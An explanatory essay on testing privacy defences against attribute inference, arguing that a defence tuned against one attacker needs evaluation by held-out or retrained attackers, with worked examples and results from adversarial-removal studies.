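# Testing a defence with attackers it was not tuned against

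## What does it mean to keep the attacker inside the defence's own loop?

Attribute inference means working out a private fact about a person from data that never states it, such as an author's sex from a blog post or a speaker's identity from a disguised recording. Researchers defend against it by altering text, speech or a model's internal data until the fact becomes hard to infer. To test a defence, they run an attacker, which is a model or procedure that tries to recover the fact from the altered data. Many designers also use an attacker while building the defence. If they use the same attacker for both, its low score in the final test may only show that the defence works against that attacker.

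A defence may need to hide personal facts that a text only implies. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied how well language models guess personal facts from online comments, and published synthetic comments modelled on real ones. In one, a Swiss student argues that 17 is too early to finish high school. The student writes that people in Switzerland take the school-leaving exam at 18 or 19, and then "it was obligatory RS before i could start uni". The comment never mentions the student's sex, but RS stands for *Rekrutenschule*, the Swiss army's basic training, which is compulsory only for men, so a reader who knows this can infer with some confidence that the student is male.

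Here, the *protected attribute*, the fact a defence is supposed to hide, is the author's sex. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) use the same term in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* for facts such as race or gender that a hiring or credit decision ought to ignore.

The *chance level* is the score an attacker gets by guessing without reading anything. *REAN* (2026), a study of anonymised heart recordings, lists chance as 0.5 for sex, 0.2 for age group and about 0.005 for identity. The figure depends on the data: on a forum where 80% of authors are men, an attacker that always answers "male" is right 80% of the time, so 80% accuracy there is no evidence of a leak. When the attacker is a language model, chance should be measured. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave the model the same multiple-choice question with no document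 attached. For a two-way question about sex, the answer depended largely on which option came first, so they balanced the order.

*Leakage* is the extent to which some attacker beats chance once it has the protected output. Duong and colleagues put it on a scale. Let π be the probability the attacker gives to the true answer with no text, and p the probability it gives after reading the text. Leakage is then

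(p − π) / (1 − π),

the share of the distance from the blind guess to certainty that the text supplies. Suppose an attacker gives "male" 0.5 without the Swiss comment and 0.95 with it. Leakage is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. If a rewritten comment brings the attacker down to 0.6, leakage falls to 0.2. Negative values count as zero under this rule, so an attacker that now confidently answers "female" gets the same zero as an attacker with no idea.

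Elazar and Goldberg say an attribute has *leaked* if someone can train a classifier that predicts it above chance, and is *guarded* if no such classifier can exist. Testing these defences is difficult mostly because one successful attacker is enough to establish a leak, while one failed attacker does not establish that the attribute is guarded.

Deleting the comment would bring every attacker down to chance, so a defence also has to preserve *utility*, which is how much of the original's usefulness survives. What counts as useful depends on the job. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a voice anonymisation competition, checks whether software can still transcribe the altered speech and recognise the speaker's emotion. For clinical cases, *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the altered text still supports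 the right diagnosis. Changing the Swiss comment to "I had something compulsory to finish before university" would keep the student's point about late starts and remove the mention of the army.

### The loop

A defence with an attacker inside it works in four steps.

1. The defence changes the input.
2. The attacker guesses the protected attribute from the changed version.
3. A scoring rule rates the guess, usually alongside a measure of utility.
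4. The designer, or an algorithm working for the designer, adjusts the defence to lower the attacker's score.

The cycle then repeats. With the Swiss comment, a first pass might spell out "RS" as "army training", which leaves the attacker's confidence unchanged. A second pass might try "something compulsory", which lowers it. The process finds the words that mattered without anyone having to write a rule about Swiss conscription.

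That is the main reason designers like the loop. The usual alternative is software that recognises and masks names, places, dates and ages, but it misses clues that take knowledge to interpret. In another of the comments from Staab and colleagues, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn". The comment has no place name to mask, but the manoeuvre is closely associated with Melbourne. *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*, a follow-up by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), gives the case of a writer who says "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released" and then states a present age of 25. Masking the 25 doesn't hide the writer's age, because a reader can work it out from the phone's release in 2007. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, built a collection of more than 7,800 comments that pose this kind of difficulty.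 They gave language models invented profiles and told them to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating its facts. Researchers now test rewriters on these comments.

Writing style poses a similar problem. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) divides the tools that disguise authorship into those that get feedback from a classifier and those that do not. Tools in the second group split and join sentences, simplify text, or translate it into other languages and back. They don't measure whether a change made the author harder to identify, and they struggle to hide the author without also damaging the meaning. Feedback lets a designer concentrate edits where they help hide the author and leave the other sentences alone.

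### Three ways to use the attacker's answer

The three common forms of the loop differ in what passes from the attacker back to the defence.

In the first form the defence and the attacker are neural networks, and the designer trains them together. Elazar and Goldberg describe the standard arrangement. An encoder h turns a tweet x into a list of numbers, h(x). A classifier c reads those numbers to do some useful task, such as predicting the tweet's sentiment y. An adversary, adv, reads the same numbers to predict the protected attribute z. Writing L for the size of a prediction error, the adversary trains to minimise

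L(adv(h(x)), z),

while the encoder and the task classifier train to minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z).

The minus sign puts the attacker in the loop, because the encoder does better whenever the adversary does worse. A technique called gradient reversal flips the sign of the adversary's training signal on its way back to the encoder, so each step adjusts the encoder to make this particular adversary do worse. The designer needs full access to the adversary's internals to do this.

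Search needs much less access. Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, present Mutant-X, a program that disguises a document's author using only the answers of an attribution classifier, a model that names the likeliest author from a list. Mutant-X makes several copies of the document and swaps about 5% of the words in each for near neighbours in meaning, "smart" becoming "wise" or "message" becoming "letter". It also splices some copies together, the first half of one joined to the second half of another. Then it queries the classifier about every candidate x and computes a fitness score against the original document A:

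F(x, A) = 1 / (αC(x) + (1 − α)(1 − M(x, A))).

C(x) is the classifier's confidence in its attribution, and M(x, A) measures similarity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. Fitness rises as confidence falls and as similarity grows. The weight α is 0.75, so a drop in confidence counts three times as much as an equal gain in similarity. The five fittest candidates advance after each round, for up to 25 rounds. The search stops early if the classifier attributes a candidate to somebody else, so success is defined entirely by one classifier's output.

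Language models made a third form practical, in which the attacker returns written feedback or a reward. In the 2024 system from Staab and colleagues, one model infers personal facts from a comment and a second rewrites the comment using those inferences. They repeat this until the first model can infer nothing more or they reach the maximum number of rounds. In their example, the first round catches direct references to the author's sex and the second catches subtler wording. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) converts the attacker's answers into a numerical reward and trains the rewriter on it. The rewriter produces eight versions of a text, a frozen language model scores each as both attacker and judge of utility, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely.

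A defence can also combine these forms. Loiseau and colleagues leave the rewriting model unchanged and evolve its instructions. A language model proposes revisions based on the feedback, and they keep the variants with good privacy and utility scores.

### Replacing the judge

All three forms push the attacker's score down, so the procedure is designed to end with a low score. Using that score to grade the defence is like grading a student on the practice questions, where a good mark doesn't show whether the student understood the subject or memorised the answers.

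Machine-learning researchers routinely test a system on texts it never met in training. That helps less when the defence is scored by the same attacker it was tuned against. Suppose a classifier recognises male authors by vocabulary and ignores sentence rhythm. A defence tuned against it can change the vocabulary and leave the rhythm intact, and it will fool the classifier on new texts just as it did on the old ones. A convincing test therefore needs a different attacker as well as new texts.

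When reading a paper's methods, it is easy to confuse testing on new texts with testing against a new attacker. Loiseau and colleagues divide their texts into a training set and a validation set, but the same privacy and utility metrics guide the search on both. For their main evaluation, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh use texts the rewriter had not seen in training and also replace the frozen model that supplied the reward with GLM-5, a different and more powerful language model.

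An attacker can be inside the loop without supplying gradients or advice. If a designer builds ten versions of a defence and publishes the one that does best against some classifier, the designer has used that classifier to select the defence, so the published version's score against it is biased upward. The important facts about an attacker are therefore its part in the defence's history and the information it has when the test begins.

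| Attacker | Part in making the defence | What it has seen or been told |
|---|---|---|
| In-loop | Its score or feedback helped to build, tune or select the defence | Outputs from the defence during development |
| Held-out | None | Whatever its own training contained, with no role for this defence's development |
| Retrained | Its new training starts after the defence is finished | The defence's outputs, with the true attribute as label |
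| Rule-aware | Varies | A description of how the defence changes its input |

Duong and colleagues give examples of three of the rows. They used GPT-4o-mini while designing their text editor, which makes it an in-loop attacker, and kept models from the Llama and Qwen families out of the design. They also built a deliberately reversible editor that replaces words revealing a person's sex with the opposite-sex forms, such as "he" for "she", and then told GPT-4o-mini about the swap, which made it a rule-aware attacker as well. Because the rows can overlap, a careful description of a test includes both which attacker was used and what information it had.

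Retraining suits cases where the attacker can get hold of the defence itself. Tomashenko and colleagues assume this for voices. Their attacker runs recordings of known speakers through the same anonymiser as the user and trains a speaker-recognition system on the output. It does not need the user's original recordings. For writing, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, describe three attackers who know progressively more. The first does not suspect any disguise and has trained only on original documents. The second knows that the text has been disguised but not with which program, and trains on the output of several. The third knows the program and trains only on its output.

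When the retrained attacker works on a model's internal data, researchers usually call it a *probe*, a classifier they train afterwards to test whether an attribute can still be read from that data. Elazar and Goldberg give their probe the finished encoder's output and the true labels, but not the encoder or the original tweets. Researchers also train probes on text.

A held-out attacker and a retrained one can fail for different reasons. Haroon and colleagues call the classifier inside the defence C and the one an adversary actually uses C′. A defence that beats C may or may not beat C′. But if C′ was trained only on ordinary writing, it may misclassify disguised text just because that text is unfamiliar. Training C′ on the defence's own outputs removes unfamiliarity as an explanation for its failure.

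## Why can the attacker's score fall while the information stays?

A defence can lower an attacker's score by removing clues from the protected output or by making this attacker worse at reading them, and tuning the defence to lower that score favours both equally.

Write s(a, D) for the score that attacker a gets against defence D, with higher meaning better guesses. Call the in-loop attacker a₀, and let G be the class of attackers the defence has to withstand, for example every classifier that a data broker could train in a week. If a₀ belongs to G, then

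s(a₀, D) ≤ max over a in G of s(a, D).

The loop lowers the left side, but the privacy of the people in the data depends on the right side, because a real attacker can use whichever method works best. The in-loop score is therefore only a lower bound on the leakage. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) calls a₀ a "proxy adversary" because it stands in for a real adversary whom the designer doesn't know. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) makes the same point about attacks that reconstruct training images from an image classifier.

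### Two cues

We can put numbers on the earlier example of a classifier that reads vocabulary and ignores sentence rhythm. Suppose half the authors on a forum are men. Vocabulary (cue A) matches the author's sex 90% of the time, and rhythm (cue B) matches it 80% of the time. The cues are independent given the author's sex, so men with untypical vocabulary are no more likely than other men to have an untypical rhythm, and the same is true of women. The in-loop attacker reads only A, so it is right 90% of the time.

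On the original texts, no attacker can do better than that. When the two cues agree, they are right 97% of the time (0.72/0.74). When they disagree, A is right 69% of the time (0.18/0.26). An attacker that reads both cues therefore gives the same answers as one that reads only A. A designer who compared the two attackers at this stage would reasonably conclude that rhythm didn't matter.

Now the defence randomises A, choosing male-typical or female-typical vocabulary by coin flip. The fixed attacker's accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance. An attacker retrained on the new texts learns to ignore vocabulary and use the rhythm instead, and its accuracy is 80%.

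Alternatively, the defence reverses A, giving every author the vocabulary typical of the other value. The fixed attacker is then right only 10% of the time. A retrained attacker learns that the vocabulary is reversed and is right 90% of the time, as it would be with no defence.

| What the defence does | Fixed attacker, reads only A | Best retrained attacker | Information left about the attribute |
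|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 0.636 bits |
| Randomises A | 50% | 80% | 0.278 bits |
| Reverses A | 10% | 90% | 0.636 bits |
| Randomises A and B | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The fixed attacker's score is the same whether the defence randomises one cue or both, although only randomising both gives full protection. The score is lowest for reversal, which protects nobody from an attacker who retrains. Minimising this score will therefore lead to reversal if the search reaches it. Duong and colleagues designed their sex-swapping editor to produce this kind of misdirection.

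One response is to count a reliably wrong attacker as successful too. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) does this with an optimal adversary that can reach the worst case by predicting either the attribute or its opposite. Another response is to change the defence's goal. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) introduces MaxEnt-ARL, which trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible instead of making it wrong. In the forum example, this goal would remove the incentive to reverse A. It would do nothing about B, because an attacker that reads only A is already as uncertain as it can be once A is random.

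*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports a measured example of a second cue. The attackers examine a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a language model, for signs that particular data went into training. Removing targeted tokens cut a naive attacker's AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance, to 0.548, but an attacker that adapted by switching to a different statistic reached 0.694.

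### When the two sides are equal

The in-loop score is an accurate measure of protection when a₀ is the best attacker in G against the defence under test. At the start of the forum example it was. It stopped being the best as soon as the defence changed A, so the condition has to hold again for every defence the loop tries. In symbols, the loop has to solve

min over D of [ max over a in G of s(a, D) ],

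finding the inner maximum afresh each time D changes.

Theory covers this ideal case. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a similar contest, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to tell it from real data. The paper has a proof that the generator's output converges to the real distribution if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. For a privacy defence, the best attacker works out the true probability of each attribute value given everything in the output, and picks the more likely one. That attacker is easy to describe but much harder to find with a real network and a finite dataset.

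In practice the inner maximum gets only a few steps of training. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) cites generative systems that update the discriminator five times, or only twice, for each update of the generator. This is well founded only if each change to the generator is small enough that the best discriminator hardly changes, and reversing a cue is a large change. Suppose the in-loop attacker on the forum needs a hundred updates to learn that the vocabulary cue has been reversed, but gets only five before the defence changes again. The defence can flip A back whenever the attacker is about to catch up. If training happens to stop just after a flip, the attacker's logged accuracy will be 10%, even though the vocabulary reveals as much as before.

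Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, tested this kind of joint training on a problem with a known perfect answer. Each data point had two coordinates. One group sat in two clusters above the horizontal axis and the other in two clusters below it, so the second coordinate revealed the group. Flipping the signs of both coordinates for one group would place its points exactly over the other's, and a classifier could still do the useful task almost perfectly. Across 100 random starting points, adversarial training rarely found a representation that hid the group.

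Even a fully trained attacker may miss information because it comes from too narrow a class of models. On the Adult dataset of US census records, Balunović and colleagues studied LAFTR, a method whose built-in adversary was a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons. Adversaries of that kind recovered the sensitive attribute 72.05% of the time, while a network with three layers of 200 neurons recovered it 84.58% of the time from the same representations. Training the small adversary for longer would not necessarily have closed this gap, because even the best attacker of that size may perform poorly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that removal guided by such a classifier can fail even under favourable conditions.

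A designer can avoid searching for the best attacker by choosing an encoder for which that attacker's accuracy can be calculated. Balunović and colleagues did this with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that let the designer compute how likely each output is for each group. From those likelihoods they get the statistical distance Δ, the largest gap any yes/no classifier can produce between its rates of "yes" for the two groups. With groups of equal size, no attacker's accuracy can exceed (1 + Δ)/2. In the forum example with A randomised, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the ceiling is 80%, which the retrained attacker reached.

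On Adult, the calculated ceiling on the attacker's score was 61.12%, and the trained attacker scored 59.56%. Accuracy on the useful task was 84.43%, against about 86% for the adversarial methods, so the guarantee lowered accuracy by about a point and a half. The guarantee depends on good estimates of the original data's distribution, which are easier to get for a census table than for free text.

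### Changes that can be undone

The last column of the table gives mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally common values, the attribute starts with one bit of uncertainty. A cue that matches it with probability q leaves

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits, and so supplies 1 − h(q). Cue A supplies 0.531 bits and cue B 0.278. Together they supply 0.636, less than the sum, because part of what B reveals is already in A.

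The direction a cue points doesn't affect this calculation, so a cue that matches 10% of the time carries the same 0.531 bits as one that matches 90% of the time. More generally, mutual information stays the same under any invertible change, meaning one that somebody could undo exactly. By the data processing inequality, a theorem, computing on data can't add information about the attribute, so the changed data contain no more of it than the original. Undoing the change is also a computation, so the original contains no more than the changed data, and the two amounts must be equal.

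In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) found that a classifier trained on some adversarially trained representations couldn't predict the sensitive attribute. But when they applied standard scaling, which subtracts each column's average and divides by its spread, classifiers no more complex than the original adversary predicted the attribute easily. Balunović and colleagues essentially reproduced the result on MaxEnt-ARL, where the adversary in training scored 50.00% and one with simple preprocessing scored 85.18%.

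Scaling probably helped because the representation had made the attribute hard for ordinary training to find, perhaps by storing it in tiny variations around large values. Scaling can't have added the information, since anyone who knows the averages and spreads can reverse it. It also doesn't give a neural network a new ability, because the network's first layer can already shift and stretch its inputs. The class of attackers therefore already included one that could recover the attribute, but training hadn't found it.

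Gupta and colleagues also show why adversarial training allows this. Let r be the probabilities an attacker gives to each value of the attribute Z after seeing the output X, and let p be the true probabilities. Then

I(Z; X) = [H(Z) + average log₂ r(Z given X)] + average KL(p, r).

I is the mutual information and H(Z) is the starting uncertainty. The bracket is the number of bits by which this attacker's forecasts improve on a blind guess. KL measures how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities, and it is never negative, so the bracket is a lower bound on the information. Adversarial training lowers the bracket, which it can do by reducing the information or by making the forecasts worse while the information stays the same.

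In the forum example, an attacker that relies on vocabulary with 90% confidence starts with a bracket of 0.531 bits out of the 0.636 available. After reversal, the bracket falls to about −2.0 because the attacker is now wrong nine times in ten, still with 90% confidence. The information is still 0.636 bits, so the whole improvement in the defence's score came from the KL term.

An upper bound on mutual information would be a much better target, because it limits every attacker. With a balanced two-way attribute, an attacker can't reach accuracy q unless the output contains at least 1 − h(q) bits about the attribute, where h is the binary entropy function. Gupta and colleagues prove a related result for fairness, that a cap on the information also caps how differently any decision rule can treat two groups on average.

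The normalizing flows are invertible, yet they hide the attribute because they use a different transformation for each group. On the forum, this would mean reversing only the men's vocabulary. It would then look female-typical 90% of the time, just like the women's, and cue A would reveal nothing. Someone who already knew an author's sex could undo the change, but an attacker doesn't know which of the two inverses to apply.

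### Choosing the lowest score

A score can also fall through luck. Suppose a designer makes eight rewrites of the same collection that all leak equally, so the attacker's true accuracy is 80% on each. The designer measures accuracy on 100 texts per rewrite. Chance alone gives each measurement a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The designer publishes the rewrite with the lowest score.

If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the lowest of eight scores falls on average 1.42 standard deviations below the true value. The published figure would be about 74%, even though privacy had not improved. Statisticians call this the winner's curse (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*).

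The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four and 1.77 for the best of sixteen. For other well-behaved kinds of noise, *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln K) standard deviations for K candidates, or about 2.04 for eight. Adding test texts reduces the effect more than removing candidates does. With 1,600 texts per rewrite, the standard deviation drops to one point, and the published score would be too low by only 1.4 points.

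The rewrites usually differ somewhat in how much they leak, so part of the winner's lead is real. In Hu and Tang's model, that part is v²/(v² + e²) of the lead, where v is the standard deviation of the true differences and e is that of the measurement noise. If both are 4 points, the best of eight rewrites appears to beat the average by about 8 points, of which 4 are real. If all the rewrites leak equally, v is zero and none of the lead is real.

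Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a version if it scored better on a small set of test items. When the loop used 16 items for selection, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a program that evolves a model's instructions much as Loiseau and colleagues evolve an anonymiser's. On a set of maths problems, with 16 items for selection, GEPA's scores showed a 6.2-point improvement for instructions that were actually 0.9 points worse. These loops optimised task accuracy, not privacy, but they selected candidates in the same way, by keeping the one that looked best.

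Re-scoring the winner on unused texts deals with this problem with fairly little work. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 fresh items were enough to remove the average bias, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. But re-scoring can't detect a rewrite that won by reversing the vocabulary, because the same attacker would score 10% on the fresh texts too.

### Information an attacker can use

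Mutual information puts no limit on the attacker's data or computing power, so it is too strict for many purposes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted military messages that are encrypted. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, so by this measure the encryption has hidden almost nothing. But the messages are close to useless to anyone who can't break the code.

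Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use. The *V-information* from an output X to an attribute Z is

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z given X).

H_V(Z given X) is the smallest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve after seeing X, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the true answer. H_V(Z) is the same quantity when the predictor does not see X. If V contains every possible function, H_V(Z) minus H_V(Z given X) is ordinary mutual information.

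On the forum with A randomised, the usable information is zero for predictors that read only vocabulary and 0.278 bits for predictors that also read rhythm. With A reversed, it is zero for predictors that can only use vocabulary in its original direction or ignore it. It rises to 0.531 bits for those that can learn the direction, and to 0.636 bits for those that can also read rhythm. V therefore plays the same role here as G does in the inequality. Widening the family cannot reduce the usable information, provided the narrower family could already make the best guess without seeing the input.

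Processing data can also increase its usable information, though not its mutual information. Decrypting a message does this, as did standard scaling of the representations that Gupta and colleagues studied. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. A fair privacy test must therefore let the attacker preprocess what it receives.

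For most defences, usable information is the more practical target. To remove all Shannon information about the author, a rewriter might have to destroy the text, since even a comment's topic can correlate with the author's age or sex. Usable information is also easier to measure. Shannon information is hard to estimate from samples when the data have many dimensions, but Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating V-information shrinks as the sample grows, provided V isn't too complex.

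A shortage of labelled examples also limits attackers, but the limit may be weak. In an experiment in *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026), attackers learned to reconstruct the numerical representations of news texts from deliberately distorted versions. An attacker with about 60% of the training pairs did nearly as well as one with all of them. If a defence relies on attackers having little data, its evaluation should plot their performance against the number of training examples to show how many they would need.

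The weak point of the approach is the choice of V. If V contains only the same kind of model as the in-loop attacker, measuring usable information will miss what the loop misses. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on three datasets common in fairness research, by training representations against one family of attackers and then attacking them with another. The defences usually held best against the family they had trained with. In one case, the training attacker predicted each point's attribute from those of its neighbours, and the defence mixed the two groups more evenly. A simple two-layer neural network still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.857.

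Encryption's safety depends on a secret key and on years of public attempts to break the method without one. A rewriter that disguises text normally has no key, so a realistic V has to include attackers retrained on its outputs.

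## What does a new classifier find in data the built-in adversary calls clean?

In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg tested a defence that trains an encoder jointly with an adversary. They trained the encoder until the adversary did no better than chance and the defence seemed to be working, then trained a new classifier on the finished encoder's output. In every setting they tried, the new classifier recovered the author's race, gender or age more often than chance.

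Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with a gradient reversal layer between it and the adversary. In the forward pass, this layer gives the encoder's output to the adversary unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. λ sets how much weight hiding the attribute gets relative to the useful task, and they used 1 by default.

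### The 2018 experiment

For race, they took 166,000 training tweets from a corpus in which authors are labelled by location and word choice, using African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. For gender and age (18–34 against 35 and over), they took 160,000 tweets from a collection by 436 users whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. They kept another 10,000 tweets from each source for scoring. The encoder's useful task was to predict either the sentiment of emojis removed from a tweet or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the classes so that chance was 50% and knowing the task's answer did not help in guessing the attribute.

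With sentiment as the task and race as the attribute, the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and scored on the same tweets, reached 56.0%.

| Useful task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no defence | New classifier, after adversarial training | Reported gap to the adversary |
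|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points |

The first gap doesn't match the text, since 56.0 minus 49.0 is 7. A note elsewhere in the paper treats accuracy below 50% as being as informative as accuracy above it, so the table may have counted the adversary's 49.0% as 51.0%.

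The defence removed 59% of the race signal in the sentiment task and 39% in the mention task, measured by how far the new classifier's accuracy was above 50%. It removed only 22% of the age signal and 16% of the gender signal, though the built-in adversary was close to chance there too.

The new classifier had no advantage in size or data, so the adversary must have missed the attribute because of how it was trained. It was trained against an encoder that kept changing, while the new classifier was trained on the output of a finished one. Networks of the adversary's size could still recover the attribute from that output.

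Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had cleaned its training tweets perfectly and failed only on new ones. They trained classifiers on 90% of the encoded training tweets and tested them on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the training tweets leaked as well. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy for race in the sentiment task was 59.7%, higher than the original 56.0%.

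Some people can also face a much larger risk than the average of 56% suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten random starting points. At least nine of the ten new classifiers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. Many of these tweets had telling words or grammar, such as "Going over Bae house". The words behind the consistent predictions tended to be rarer, perhaps because they appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

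### Stronger adversaries

To strengthen the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised λ as high as 5, and trained against several adversaries at once. Each change helped in some settings, but none stopped the leak.

For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary and no other value of λ lowered the new classifier's accuracy below 56.0%, but five adversaries together lowered it to 54.8%. For gender, the 8,000-unit adversary lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%, and five adversaries lowered it to 54.1%. Age was less predictable. A 500-unit adversary lowered accuracy to 54.3%, but with 5,000 units it was 60.2%, higher than with no defence.

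Strengthening the adversarial training also damaged the main task. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier never got above 50%, and with ten adversaries the main task would not train. Neither combining the methods nor resetting the adversary's weights at intervals helped. The best settings probably look slightly better than they are, because Elazar and Goldberg used the new classifier's score to choose them.

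The balanced data made the problem easier than it often is in practice. When 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80% in the other class came from the other group, the new classifier predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without a defence and 60.6% with the standard adversary. Every larger adversary leaked more than the standard one, with accuracies between 63.8% and 69.4%. Using five adversaries gave the lowest accuracy, 58.6%.

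The same failure has occurred in biology, with an adversary that got more training. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene expression. They wanted the prediction to work across laboratories, so they tried to hide each sample's sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. To make the adversary a strong attacker, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. During training, its predictions of these attributes became less and less correlated with the true values.

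They then trained a logistic regression on the finished representation, and it still recovered a considerable amount about the attributes. It outperformed the multi-layer adversary despite being a much simpler model that can only draw straight boundaries. Its accuracy mostly fell as they increased the adversary's weight, though not steadily. Paul and colleagues point out that some of this leakage may be unavoidable, because an encoder can't completely hide an attribute that is related to the age it has to predict.

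### Does the leak carry over to new people?

A year after the original experiment, Elazar co-wrote a critique of it, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which asked whether the new classifiers had learned anything general about gender and age. Phrases like "as a mother" indicate gender in almost any text. Other clues work only in one kind of text, and some are coincidences in a particular sample. A classifier that relies on such coincidences would reveal little about anyone outside the sample.

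After adversarial training, probes retrained on the original gender and age tweets still beat chance on held-back tweets from the same collection by authors who weren't in the training data, scoring 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. The gender probe got 52.6% on tweets by 100 newly collected authors, which was not significantly above chance. It got 50.7% on a third Twitter set and 50% or slightly less on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. The age probe was near chance on reviews and social media but reached 55.1% on blogs.

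Probes trained on the undefended encoder transferred just as badly. The age probe scored 67.9% on the original collection and between 50.3% and 51.0% elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the 2018 evidence didn't show that either encoder was biased beyond that sample.

The criticism is sound for gender and age, where all the evidence came from 436 users. It does not cover race, which Barrett and colleagues didn't test. The 59.7% result shows that race also leaked in new tweets, but those tweets came from the same corpus, where the labels depended partly on the tweets' words. Nobody in this exchange tested the race probe on a separate corpus.

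How much transfer matters depends on what the defence is for. If a company worries that its hiring model will treat groups differently, a correlation that vanishes on new applicants may do little harm. But a privacy attacker who knows the gender of a few thousand users on a platform can train on them and attack the others, without needing clues that work on hotel reviews. Barrett and colleagues tested old probes on the new collections but did not train new ones there, so their results don't show that such an attack would fail.

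### Why a classifier is a poor guide to removal

Kumar and colleagues studied a probe under ideal conditions. In their model, some coordinates of a representation hold only the attribute, others hold only the useful task, and the attribute's coordinates are enough to classify everyone correctly. They proved that a probe can still put weight on the task's coordinates, because standard training tends to produce the boundary with the largest *margin*, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point.

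In a small example, each person has two numbers, m and s. The sign of m gives the person's profession, and the sign of s gives their sex. Four kinds of people are equally common.

| Profession m | Sex s | m + s | s − m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −4 |

Profession and sex are unrelated here. A probe could identify everyone's sex from s alone, with a margin of 1, or from m + s, with a margin of 2/√2 (about 1.41). Max-margin training picks m + s because its margin is larger.

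Suppose a defence deletes whatever the probe relied on, leaving only s − m. For the first two kinds of people, both facts are gone, including the profession the defence was supposed to keep. For the other two, the sign of s − m still reveals their sex. An attacker who guesses for the first half and uses the sign for the second is right 75% of the time. A second round of deletion would stop the leak but leave no data.

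Kumar and colleagues found this kind of damage in practice. They started with text classifiers that ignored the protected attribute, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. When the attribute and the task were correlated, repeated deletion reduced a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences to random guessing, and classifiers on two Twitter datasets ended below 60% accuracy. Stopping early wasn't safe, because the first few rounds could make a classifier depend more on the attribute.

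They also proved that, under similar assumptions, an encoder in adversarial training can mix the attribute into its output, give the adversary exactly the same accuracy as a clean encoder would, and have a larger margin on the useful task. Under a further assumption, this encoder also scores better than the clean one on the combined training objective. The proofs assume linear classifiers on top of a fixed representation, but adversarial training also failed to remove the attribute fully in experiments without those restrictions.

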